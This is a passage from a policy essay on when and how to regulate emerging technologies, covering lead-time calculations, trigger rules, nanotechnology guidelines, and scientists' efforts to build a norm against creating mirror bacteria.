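Parson also disputes Collingridge's leading example, nuclear power. Regulators could not calculate the risk of a rare accident precisely, but they had only a few sites to watch, the operators were technically competent, and nearly everyone agreed on the need for strict safety. Parson cites about 35 early deaths from the Chernobyl accident and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, but the argument is still a good reply to the claim that nobody could make nuclear power safe. It doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that large, expensive plants are hard to abandon if they prove to be a mistake.

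Neither Collingridge nor Parson helps much with technologies that could cause extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. But rules are also decisions, and some are easier to correct than others. A government that restricts an experiment that seems dangerous can lift the restriction if it later learns the experiment was safe, but it can't recall an organism that has spread around the world.

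### A worked example of lead time

Suppose forecasters think a technology is equally likely to arrive before or after eight years from now. They describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. This suits arrival dates because the time can't be negative and may be very long. With a spread of 0.7 on the log scale, there is about a two-in-three chance of arrival between 4 and 16 years from now. The probability of arrival within t years is:

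P(T < t) = Φ(ln(t/8) ÷ 0.7)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that a rule takes five years to enact. If work starts now, the chance that the technology arrives before the rule is Φ(−0.67), or 25%. If the government waits three years to start, the rule takes effect in year eight and the chance rises to 50%.

| Years of waiting | Rule takes effect | Chance the technology comes first | Average time without a rule |
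|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 5 | 25% | 5 months |
| 1 | Year 6 | 34% | 8 months |
| 3 | Year 8 | 50% | 18 months |
| 5 | Year 10 | 63% | 32 months |

The last column shows the average gap across all cases, counting the gap as zero when the rule is in time. Waiting three years doubles the chance of being late but roughly quadruples the average gap. The length of the gap matters most for harms that build up gradually, such as pollution, while the chance of being late matters more for a single irreversible release.

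The government also has to consider the cost of a rule that proves wrong or needless. Suppose a rule written now has a 50% chance of being a mistake, and three more years of evidence would cut this to 20%. Let H be the harm if the technology arrives before the rule, and C the cost of a mistaken rule. Starting now is better if:

0.25 × H > 0.30 × C

If a mistaken rule would cost $10 billion, mostly in delayed benefits, the harm has to exceed $12 billion. A serious pandemic would easily exceed that. If the rule would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to $24 billion. If instead there is a 40% chance that the technology never arrives, the threshold rises from $12 billion to $20 billion, because the delay then adds only 15 percentage points to the risk. People will disagree about all these inputs, but the formula shows which disagreements matter. It also shows why a rule should be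 easy to repeal. This reduces C, the cost of a mistaken rule, so the government can justify starting sooner.

Officials can often do better than either option by spending the three years on preparation. They could draft the rule, agree on definitions and train inspectors, so that enactment later takes two years instead of five. The rule would still take effect in year five, with a 25% chance of being late, but officials would have three more years of evidence. This only works if preparation shortens the process, and a finished draft is little help if most of the five years is spent winning votes.

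### What favours acting early or waiting

Irreversible harm is the strongest reason to act early. Boyd and Wilson (2021) suggest in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that the usual standard of making a risk as low as reasonably practicable may not be enough when there is no second chance.

A lack of warning signs also favours acting early, since a government that waits may learn nothing useful before the danger arrives, as RAND argues about mirror life. The case is stronger if the rule would take a long time to prepare, or if investors have put in little money so far and have less reason to fight controls. Parson argues that research is usually easier to control than products, because public funders can attach conditions to grants and researchers in a small field know one another. He contrasts this with gene-editing kits, which companies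 were already selling to hobbyists for about $200. Such tools are hard to inspect once thousands of people can use them at home.

The main reason to wait is that a technology's design is still unclear. Legislators who don't know what it will look like may ban harmless work and miss the dangerous kind. Parson mentions clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists got around by slightly changing their techniques. Terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "nanotechnology" make this worse because they cover many activities with different risks. Waiting is also reasonable when the harm can be reversed, or when regulation would delay something valuable. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by two years would result in 20,000 preventable deaths.

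These considerations often conflict. A technology that has attracted little investment usually has an unclear design too, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A government can sometimes get around this by restricting a specific outcome instead of a whole field. For example, it would not have to determine how a self-replicating machine would work before forbidding anyone to release one.

### Between precaution and permission

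Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act before the evidence is complete. Under its weak form, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this, but a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend. Under the strong form, developers have to show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it. Nobody can prove that a technology is completely safe, and a ban creates risks of its own. For instance, a ban on engineering viruses would stop work on some vaccines.

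Advocates of permissionless innovation would let people try new things by default, and rely on courts and narrow rules to deal with harm once it appears. They argue that regulators can't foresee a technology's benefits, and that early rules favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. The history of pollution gives them some support. Parson says that American drivers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators began cleaning them up, but that controls have roughly kept pace since. He counts this as success only if there is no sudden or irreversible environmental damage in the meantime. Courts also can do little after the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a global pandemic. Permissionless innovation is therefore a good default for most technologies, but not for the few that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

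Governments also have several options between the two.

| Measure | What a government does now | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | Passes a restriction that takes effect only when a stated event happens | Officials detect the event too late |
| Sunset clause | Restricts the technology until a fixed date, when the rule lapses unless legislators renew it | Legislators renew a bad rule out of habit or let a good one lapse |
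| Reporting duty | Makes developers disclose certain work or results | Some developers hide their work, or nobody reads the reports |
| Regulatory sandbox | Lets a few companies test products under supervision, with some rules relaxed | A small trial misses harms that are rare or appear only at scale |
| Reserve power | Authorises an agency to impose restrictions later without a new law | The agency hesitates, or uses the power too broadly |

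These measures work best in combination. Reporting duties supply the information that officials need to apply a trigger rule, and they take developers little time if the forms are short. A reserve power shortens the lead time, but it moves decisions from elected politicians to technical staff. Parson acknowledges this problem but argues that more delegation is necessary. He also wants early controls that can be tightened or relaxed. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, have gradually relaxed their guidelines on recombinant DNA as experience has grown.

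A sunset clause limits the harm from a mistaken rule, because the rule expires unless legislators renew it. Legislators should schedule an independent review well before the expiry date, or they may have to vote without new evidence. Sunset clauses suit rules whose main danger is holding back useful products. They are risky for rules against irreversible harm, because a single missed vote could remove the protection. It is safer to keep those rules in force and require regular reviews.

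Sandboxes are good for testing products such as financial software, where supervisors can compensate a few customers if something fails. They are unsuitable for anything that could escape from the trial and spread.

### When trigger rules fail

Trigger rules seem to solve Collingridge's dilemma, because a government can agree on restrictions before companies have much to lose and impose them only if the danger becomes real. But they work only if:

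warning time > time to detect the event + time to put the rule into effect

Suppose a reliable sign appears two years before a technology becomes dangerous. If officials need six months to confirm it and a year to impose the restrictions, they have six months to spare. If they also have to set up an inspectorate, which takes another year, they will be six months late. A government that adopts a trigger rule should therefore pay for the staff and equipment in advance.

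Some dangers give no usable sign. The first visible evidence of an engineered pathogen might be an outbreak, and the people running a secret weapons programme would not report its progress. Developers control how some other signs are measured, so they can postpone a test or adjust a product to stay just under the threshold. A threshold can also become outdated if someone finds another route to the same capability. Officials should therefore choose several signs, preferably ones that outsiders can check, and revise them regularly.

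Political pressure may be the hardest problem. By the time a trigger is about to take effect, companies may have invested billions on the assumption that it won't, and they can lobby legislators to raise the threshold. Trigger rules are even weaker when developers write their own, as AI companies do for their models, because the developers can also change them. A legal commitment is harder to change, though a legislature can still repeal it. If a harm is irreversible and the warning time is very short or unknown, a restriction that applies immediately is safer than a trigger.

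### The early alarm over molecular nanotechnology

With molecular nanotechnology, people prepared for a danger that has still not arrived. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build objects from molecules. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might outcompete living things and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as "grey goo". It had most of the features that favour early action: the harm would be irreversible, it might spread too fast to stop, and nobody had yet built an industry around the technology. But it was extremely unclear how the machines would be designed.

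Such fears motivated the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes and studies nanotechnology, to draft safety guidelines, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Twelve people, including Drexler, met for a weekend in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They were still debating whether their draft was ready to publish when Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, published a warning in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. The institute released the first public version that June (*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000).

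The sixth version of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) includes the principle that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It describes how engineers could make a machine depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, or send it encrypted instructions from outside instead of having it carry its own. Researchers, companies and governments were to score their own compliance from 0 to 5, with no penalty for a low score.

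The organisers wanted research funders to adopt the guidelines, but Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation "made acceptance difficult". He believes the guidelines started a useful dialogue, citing congressional testimony and conference sessions. These show that people heard about the guidelines, but not that anyone changed their research because of them. Formal standards were also slow to develop. Forrest, in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, complains that the International Organization for Standardization had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology" three years into its work on the subject.

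Meanwhile, the original danger came to seem less likely. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-roaming replicators. Specialised machines fixed inside a factory would be simpler and safer, so grey goo would exist only if somebody built it on purpose. Other concerns remained, especially that such factories could produce new weapons quickly and cheaply.

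Scientists also disagreed about whether the technology was possible. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reviews the debate, using a newer name for much the same idea. The Royal Society had reported finding no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to what future factories could do. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer.

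Neither condition has been close to true. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) still place the field in its early stages and complain that older, speculative papers dominate the literature. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours cites the researcher Ben Snodin, who guessed that advanced nanotechnology has a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, though he considered the guess unstable. He also estimated that the equivalent of one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. If we spread his probability evenly over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, a three-year delay in starting work on a rule adds less than one percentage point to the chance of being late, compared with 25 points in the worked example.

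The guidelines were probably worth writing, mainly because they took so little effort. A small group worked out which designs to avoid, and a future regulator could still use that work. Nobody can credit the guidelines with preventing a disaster, since nobody has been able to build a replicator.

A binding moratorium would have been much harder to justify. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) records that Joy wanted people not to develop the technology, and that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium. A ban would have had to define what it covered, and Jacobstein notes that a definition based only on size, covering anything under 100 nanometres, would include most of chemistry. Governments could have held back useful research for more than two decades to prevent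 something nobody was close to building.

For now, nanotechnology suits a trigger rule better than new restrictions. 80,000 Hours thinks warning signs, such as companies forming to develop the technology, are very likely. A funder could list a few of these signs, add technical ones such as a machine that builds most of its own parts from simple molecules, and pay a specialist to check for them once a year.

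## How to raise an alarm and build a norm among scientists

Eric Drexler could safely warn about grey goo in a popular book because no reader could have used the book to build a replicator. But a biologist who explains how to make a mild virus deadly informs terrorists as well as regulators, and can't take the information back. So before scientists can agree on a norm, the first person to notice an information hazard has to decide whom to tell.

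### Publish or keep quiet

Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same dangerous technique, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If each of 20 laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic of many well-meaning actors decides for everybody.

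The laboratories would do much better to vote, since the chance that three or more of the five get it wrong is under 1%. But they would have to find one another without spreading the secret. A vote also helps only if they make different mistakes, and five teams of chemists could all overlook the same fact about the immune system.

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a warning that would do good, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

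The case for openness is strongest when well-meaning people are heading towards a danger without knowing it and malicious people couldn't exploit the information for years. It is weak when a few people with ordinary equipment could use a published method at once. Leaving out the method helps, but people can still learn from a warning where to look.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at the MIT Media Lab, faced this choice in 2013, when he realised that CRISPR could make gene drives practical. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but a few escaped insects could alter a species across a continent. Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt almost immediately argued against using the technology for profit until there were proper safeguards. He and his colleagues published the idea and proposals for controlling it in July 2014,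 before anyone had reported building a CRISPR gene drive.

Researchers in San Diego reported a gene drive in fruit flies only eight months after the 2014 publications. Staying silent would probably have gained little time, although the publications may have encouraged some people to try. Openness also let others prepare, as the organisers of iGEM did.

Gene drives were relatively safe to disclose. They spread only as fast as a species breeds, anyone who sequences the animals' DNA can detect them, and biologists can design a second drive to overwrite the first. None of this is true of a fast-moving pathogen, so Esvelt's example doesn't show that scientists should always publish early. He was much slower to go public with the next danger he studied.

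### Who noticed the danger of mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, which means they can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA twists to the right. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed.

Louis Pasteur wondered in the nineteenth century what would happen if someone reversed the molecules of life. In 1992 chemists reported the first mirror-image protein, and others at Purdue University briefly pointed out that natural organisms could not attack a mirror organism that escaped from a laboratory. *Wired* mentioned the danger again in 2010. Hardly anyone followed up on either warning. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told Ornes that the threat had seemed almost purely theoretical because chemists were so far from making a whole mirror organism.

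Meanwhile, scientists began to work towards a mirror cell. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool, and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the foundation awarded $3 million that year to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology.

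The alarm about mirror life came from outside the field. Around 2016, staff at Open Philanthropy had begun compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone in the biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation started funding Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. The more he read about microbial growth, predators and immunity, the more he worried. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he consulted afterwards.

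A conventional horizon scan might well have missed this danger, and neither of the bioengineering scans listed it. Esvelt could spend years on one unlikely idea because he had funding to do so.

### Why a mirror bacterium might be so dangerous

James Smith, director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports work on the risk, explained the argument in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Human immune cells carry receptors that recognise common parts of bacteria, such as the protein in their tails. Each receptor fits its target as a right-handed glove fits a right hand, so it would probably fit the mirror version badly. These receptors also help switch on the slower part of the immune system, which makes large numbers of antibodies against a particular invader. So a patient might have a few antibodies that could bind to a mirror bacterium but never get the signal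 to make more.

Smith thinks a mirror bacterium could defeat several parts of the immune system at once. Some people are born with immune systems that fail in similar ways. About 30% of patients with MyD88 deficiency, whose receptors can't pass on signals properly, die before the age of two. Without a bone marrow transplant, about 75% of those with MHC class II deficiency die before the age of ten. The comparison is imperfect because many of the germs that kill these children have evolved to live in humans, which a mirror bacterium would not have done.

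Animals and plants also rely on chiral molecules to detect infections, so one mirror bacterium might infect many species. It would also have fewer natural enemies. Phages, the viruses that kill many bacteria in the wild, could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium because it could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might have trouble recognising or digesting it. If it spread through soil and water, people could catch it repeatedly from their surroundings. Smith compares this to catching Ebola from a tree, though he admits the comparison leaves out a lot of nuance.

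Critics doubt that a mirror bacterium would spread. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argues that it would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Many nutrients are chiral, meaning they have a handedness, so it would have less to eat than its rivals. Smith replies that some nutrients have no handedness and that human blood appears to contain enough of them.

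A slow-growing bacterium can still outgrow a faster one if nothing eats it. If a natural bacterium doubles every day but loses half its numbers to predators each day, its population stays level. A mirror bacterium that doubled only every three days but had no predators would become ten times as numerous in ten days. It might grow less than that if natural bacteria took most of the shared food first.

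Other critics point out that glycans, a group of carbohydrates, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. It would therefore probably recognise a mirror bacterium at least partly. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because antibodies can bind to almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps that antibody production depends on.

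Researchers can test whether our environment would poison a mirror bacterium without the danger of making one. They can expose an ordinary bacterium to mirror-image compounds, since by symmetry the result must be the same. Smith says that such compounds are toxic only at higher concentrations than those usually found in blood or the environment. A few reassuring results would not rule out danger from every possible species, however, because mirror bacteria could be as varied as ordinary bacteria.

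The evidence that a mirror bacterium could cause severe infections seems stronger than the evidence that it would overrun the biosphere, which would depend on how well it competed in many different environments. But the benefits of making one are so small that even a modest chance of global disaster is a good reason not to.

### Testing the argument in private

From late 2023, Relman, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jack Szostak and others asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One of these experts was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the 2019 grant. She became convinced of the danger and was embarrassed not to have seen it herself. In early 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, presented the argument to Glass, who told Ornes that he felt increasingly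 ill as they went through it.

By the middle of the year, Szostak and Glass were leading a working group with members from the United States, Europe, China and Japan. Before publishing anything, members briefed the White House, American research funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. They reached the Chinese government indirectly.

The group handled the information hazard well. It brought in the disciplines missing from the 2019 meeting, which made it less likely that everyone would miss the same flaw, and the scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells had a strong reason to look for errors in the argument. But the private process introduced a bias, because experts who found the argument weak had less reason to stay involved, so we can't infer from the number of signatories what a random sample of experts would think. Secrecy also meant that other laboratories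 had no reason to reconsider their work for most of the nearly three years between the restaurant conversation and publication.

### The December 2024 warning and the response

The group published its article in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts to create them.

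The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also explained why they went public, in a passage that *Technical report on mirror bacteria* reproduces. They argued that without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably have made mirror bacteria eventually, and might have made them hardier so that they were easier to grow. Making them within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, so the warning was of little immediate use to anyone malicious. Waiting would have made disclosure more dangerous, because the technical barriers will fall. The argument is convincing, partly because the basic idea had been in print since 1992, but it wouldn't justify publishing a technique that a small group could use straight away.

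*Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025. The first, in Paris, took place at the Institut Pasteur on 12–13 June 2025 (*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life*, 2025). Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) reports that the Manchester meeting that September was part of an annual synthetic biology conference, and that participants discussed which research to put off limits. The National University of Singapore co-hosted a meeting on governance on 28–29 September 2026.

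Scientists had already begun to turn the warning into a norm. In February 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, nearly 100 people signed an entreaty against creating mirror life, and other bodies followed. The entreaty, quoted in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, allows for a change of policy if research "convincingly demonstrates" that there would be no severe risk.

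| Date | Who | Position | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | Supported the main findings of the 2024 analysis | Nobody (advice) |
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells | Nobody (advice) |
| By April 2026 | The Sloan Foundation and other funders | Won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe | Their grantees |
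| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Recommended a global forum to define red lines | Nobody (advice) |
| July 2026 | The US government | Won't pay for the creation of mirror organisms | Researchers and institutions with federal funding |

The American rule has the most force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) puts the creation of mirror organisms in a category of "dangerous gain-of-function" research that federal agencies may not fund. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But officials would need a new law to stop privately funded work, and agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed guidance. In Britain, the main public research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on potential misuse, according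 to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

### What longtermist funders contributed

Open Philanthropy's staff chose the question, paid Esvelt to investigate it, helped persuade Glass and supported the work behind the report. Open Philanthropy, the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations, and the businessman Patrick Collison then supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Smith joined the effort in mid-2024, leaving work on AI and biology within two weeks of hearing the argument.

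This is one of the clearest cases of longtermist funding leading to an early warning. Somebody else might have raised the alarm eventually, but the Purdue chemists had noticed the basic problem 27 years before Open Philanthropy funded Esvelt, and nobody had examined it thoroughly in that time. The scientists contributed most of the technical knowledge and credibility, and people don't have to be longtermists to accept their conclusion.

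The funding makes some of the later endorsements less independent than they look. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on mirror biology, and it provides the secretariat for a policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2025, Smith estimated that only about ten people worldwide were working full-time on the problem, so some overlap is inevitable. The German committee examined the analysis independently, so its review is better evidence that the biology is sound.

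### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. Mirror molecules make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by co-hosts of the Singapore meeting, notes that more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. One of them, etelcalcetide, consists almost entirely of such amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. These molecules can't reproduce, so they don't pose the same danger as a mirror organism.

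Much of the argument is about mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the parts of a cell that make proteins. Adamala wants scientists to stop before making them because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to continue because mirror ribosomes could make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemists can. He sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror organism, which he considers "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

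The existing medicines do little to support Zhu's case, since companies make them without mirror ribosomes. The main benefit of mirror ribosomes would be large mirror proteins, and Smith isn't sure what people would use those for. This may be only because hardly anyone has been able to experiment with them.

Scientists also disagree about how a rule should work. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel held by GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy organisation. Gérard Escher argued there for clear, narrow red lines, while the Singapore co-hosts would increase scrutiny gradually as research combines more of the capabilities an organism would need. A physical scientist at RAND, replying in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, calls for a gap wide enough that rule-breakers could not cross it alone, even if this means giving up some useful applications.

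Smith points out that scientists can resume paused research but can't undo the publication of a method. This favours pausing work on mirror ribosomes for now. Regular reviews would help keep the pause from becoming permanent through inertia.

### Whether a norm can stop a determined actor

The RAND scientist argues that an appeal can work even if it is unlikely to persuade terrorists, because people who want to cause mass death can't do all the expensive groundwork themselves and would depend on legitimate scientists to do it.

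For now, the high cost of making a mirror bacterium supports a norm against it. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, say that experts expect it to take ten years or more, but that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might succeed sooner. Few organisations could spend that much, and fewer could do so secretly. But the unilateralist's curse applies to backers as well as to publishers. If there are five possible backers and each independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If costs fall and there are fifty, it is 92%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that progress on mirror components could widen the range of people able to try.

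Promises from a few large funders would therefore give less and less protection over time. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to make the same commitment, so that a scientist turned down by one can't simply go to another. They see this as a first step towards government regulation, which could also cover private money.

A government could already afford a project to create mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, 31 July 2026) suggests that someone might attempt it because they reject the warnings, think they could contain the organism, or believe they could control it as a weapon. In each case the person would have to disagree with the scientists about the danger, so persuading foreign experts is an important part of prevention.

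Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China. These countries would share risk assessments and agree on norms early, then add monitoring, verification and ways to reduce the incentives to develop mirror life. The United States would promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so. Such a promise would surrender an advantage in most arms races, but not in this one, because a mirror bacterium that nobody could control would be useless as a deterrent. Kalra and colleagues also argue that secrecy is impractical, since many countries have the materials and skills, and that it would encourage rivals to suspect a weapons programme.

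Openness has some chance of working with China. Chinese scientists belonged to the original working group, and one of them, Chenli Liu, runs a synthetic biology institute with about 6,000 people and advises the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. But Zhu, a leading sceptic, also works in China, and an agreement that ignored his objections might not last.

American policy makes cooperation harder. The July rules bar federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind them gives China as an example. American and Chinese scientists can still meet and compare evidence, but the American government couldn't fund a safety experiment in a Chinese laboratory.

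Verification is harder. Kalra and colleagues recommend it but say there would be few reliable warning signs. Inspectors could look for unusual purchases or large teams, but they would struggle to tell a project to build a mirror organism from one to make drugs. The strategy would mainly reduce the number of people who want to make mirror life, which is worthwhile even if it couldn't reliably catch someone making it.

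Smith cites some encouraging precedents, including the 1970s treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon. He calls it a ban on a technology that did not yet exist, but the United States had already seeded clouds over Vietnam. The treaty also bans hostile use, not research, whereas with mirror life the first successful experiment might itself cause a disaster.

Governments also have to explain the danger without exaggerating it. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends transparency, careful analogies and preparing for objections. A line about catching Ebola from trees gets attention, but scientists who use it could lose credibility with colleagues such as Ellington.

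### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into a form that could multiply in bacteria. Scientists generally kept to the pause, which lasted about seven months.

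The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar, California. The participants replaced it with provisional rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Paul Berg's letter calling for the moratorium. Most scientists could therefore continue their research under known conditions.

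Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", although people often remember it as a triumph of scientific responsibility. Eminent scientists argued on both sides, and nobody began drafting guidelines until lawyers raised the question of liability. The discussion was mostly technical and largely neglected the people the technology might affect. Still, restraint was fairly easy, because the pause was short, covered specific experiments and led to rules that let most work resume.

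### The norm that failed in 2018

The norm against gene-edited babies was much weaker than it looked. After the Napa meeting, an international summit in December 2015 declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But in a 2017 report, the US National Academies accepted that trials might one day be justified under strict conditions, which an ambitious scientist could persuade himself he had met.

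He Jiankui also had little left to invent. Researchers were already editing human embryos in the laboratory, and fertility clinics routinely transferred embryos to patients, so he could combine the two with a small team. Several foreign scientists learned of his plans, and some objected, but none raised a public alarm before the births. Chinese guidelines prohibited what he did but did not make it a specific crime. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

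Smith concludes that a norm is too weak if it lets people do everything short of the forbidden act. Human cloning may be an exception. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But cloning offered few medical benefits that doctors couldn't provide in other ways, and many countries passed laws against it.

### When norms hold

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gene-edited babies, 2015–18 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
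|---|---|---|---|
| Off limits | Two specific kinds of experiment | Clinical use until it was safe and society agreed | Creating the organism |
| Cost of restraint | A few months' delay | Fame and possible treatments | Low, unless the ban covers mirror ribosomes |
| What a rule-breaker needs | A university laboratory | A small team and a fertility clinic | Perhaps $500 million to $1 billion |
| Enforcement | Conditions on grants from 1976 | Guidelines without a specific criminal penalty | Funders' refusals, but no binding global ban |
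| Result | Scientists waited | He Jiankui broke the norm within four years | Nobody has made one |

The comparison suggests that norms hold better when they are clearly worded and require little sacrifice, though three cases can't prove which conditions matter most. Berg's request was specific and delayed scientists' work by only a few months. The norm on germline editing depended on contested judgements about safety and public agreement, and somebody who broke it could hope to become famous.

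Mirror life has some advantages over both. The forbidden outcome is clear, there is little profit in it, and the scientists who once wanted to achieve it are now among its main opponents. The work also needs so much money that funders can block it. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody pursuing a mirror bacterium. However, Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. The norm is also less than two years old.

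Scientists need to draw the line some distance before the danger. He Jiankui took the last step to gene-edited babies almost alone, whereas a rule-breaker today would have to complete years of difficult work before making a mirror bacterium. Less of that work will remain if legitimate scientists do most of it for other reasons, even if they all refuse to take the last step. The argument over mirror ribosomes therefore matters more than another declaration against making mirror bacteria.

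Finally, people who hear of a violation need somewhere to report it. The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans had no obvious authority to tell, and some may have thought a private objection was enough. Under the new American policy, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report once a year any dangerous gain-of-function work they do with other money. Other countries could copy this cheaply, but a year is a long time to wait for news of an irreversible experiment. A confidential channel for urgent reports, with staff who can contact the funder and the laboratory at once, would remove most of that delay.

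## How to prepare rules for biotechnology: DNA synthesis screening

A norm can hold back mirror bacteria for now because hardly anyone could afford to make them. Ordinary viruses are harder to control this way. In 2002 scientists reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts the cost at $300,000, and the current cost of the same genetic material at less than $1,000. The two figures may not cover quite the same things, but if they are roughly right, the price has halved about every three years.

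The Institute for Progress (IFP) is an American think tank. The essay, written by employees of Sentinel Bio, calls on governments to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Sentinel Bio is a philanthropic funder that supports some of the projects the essay recommends.

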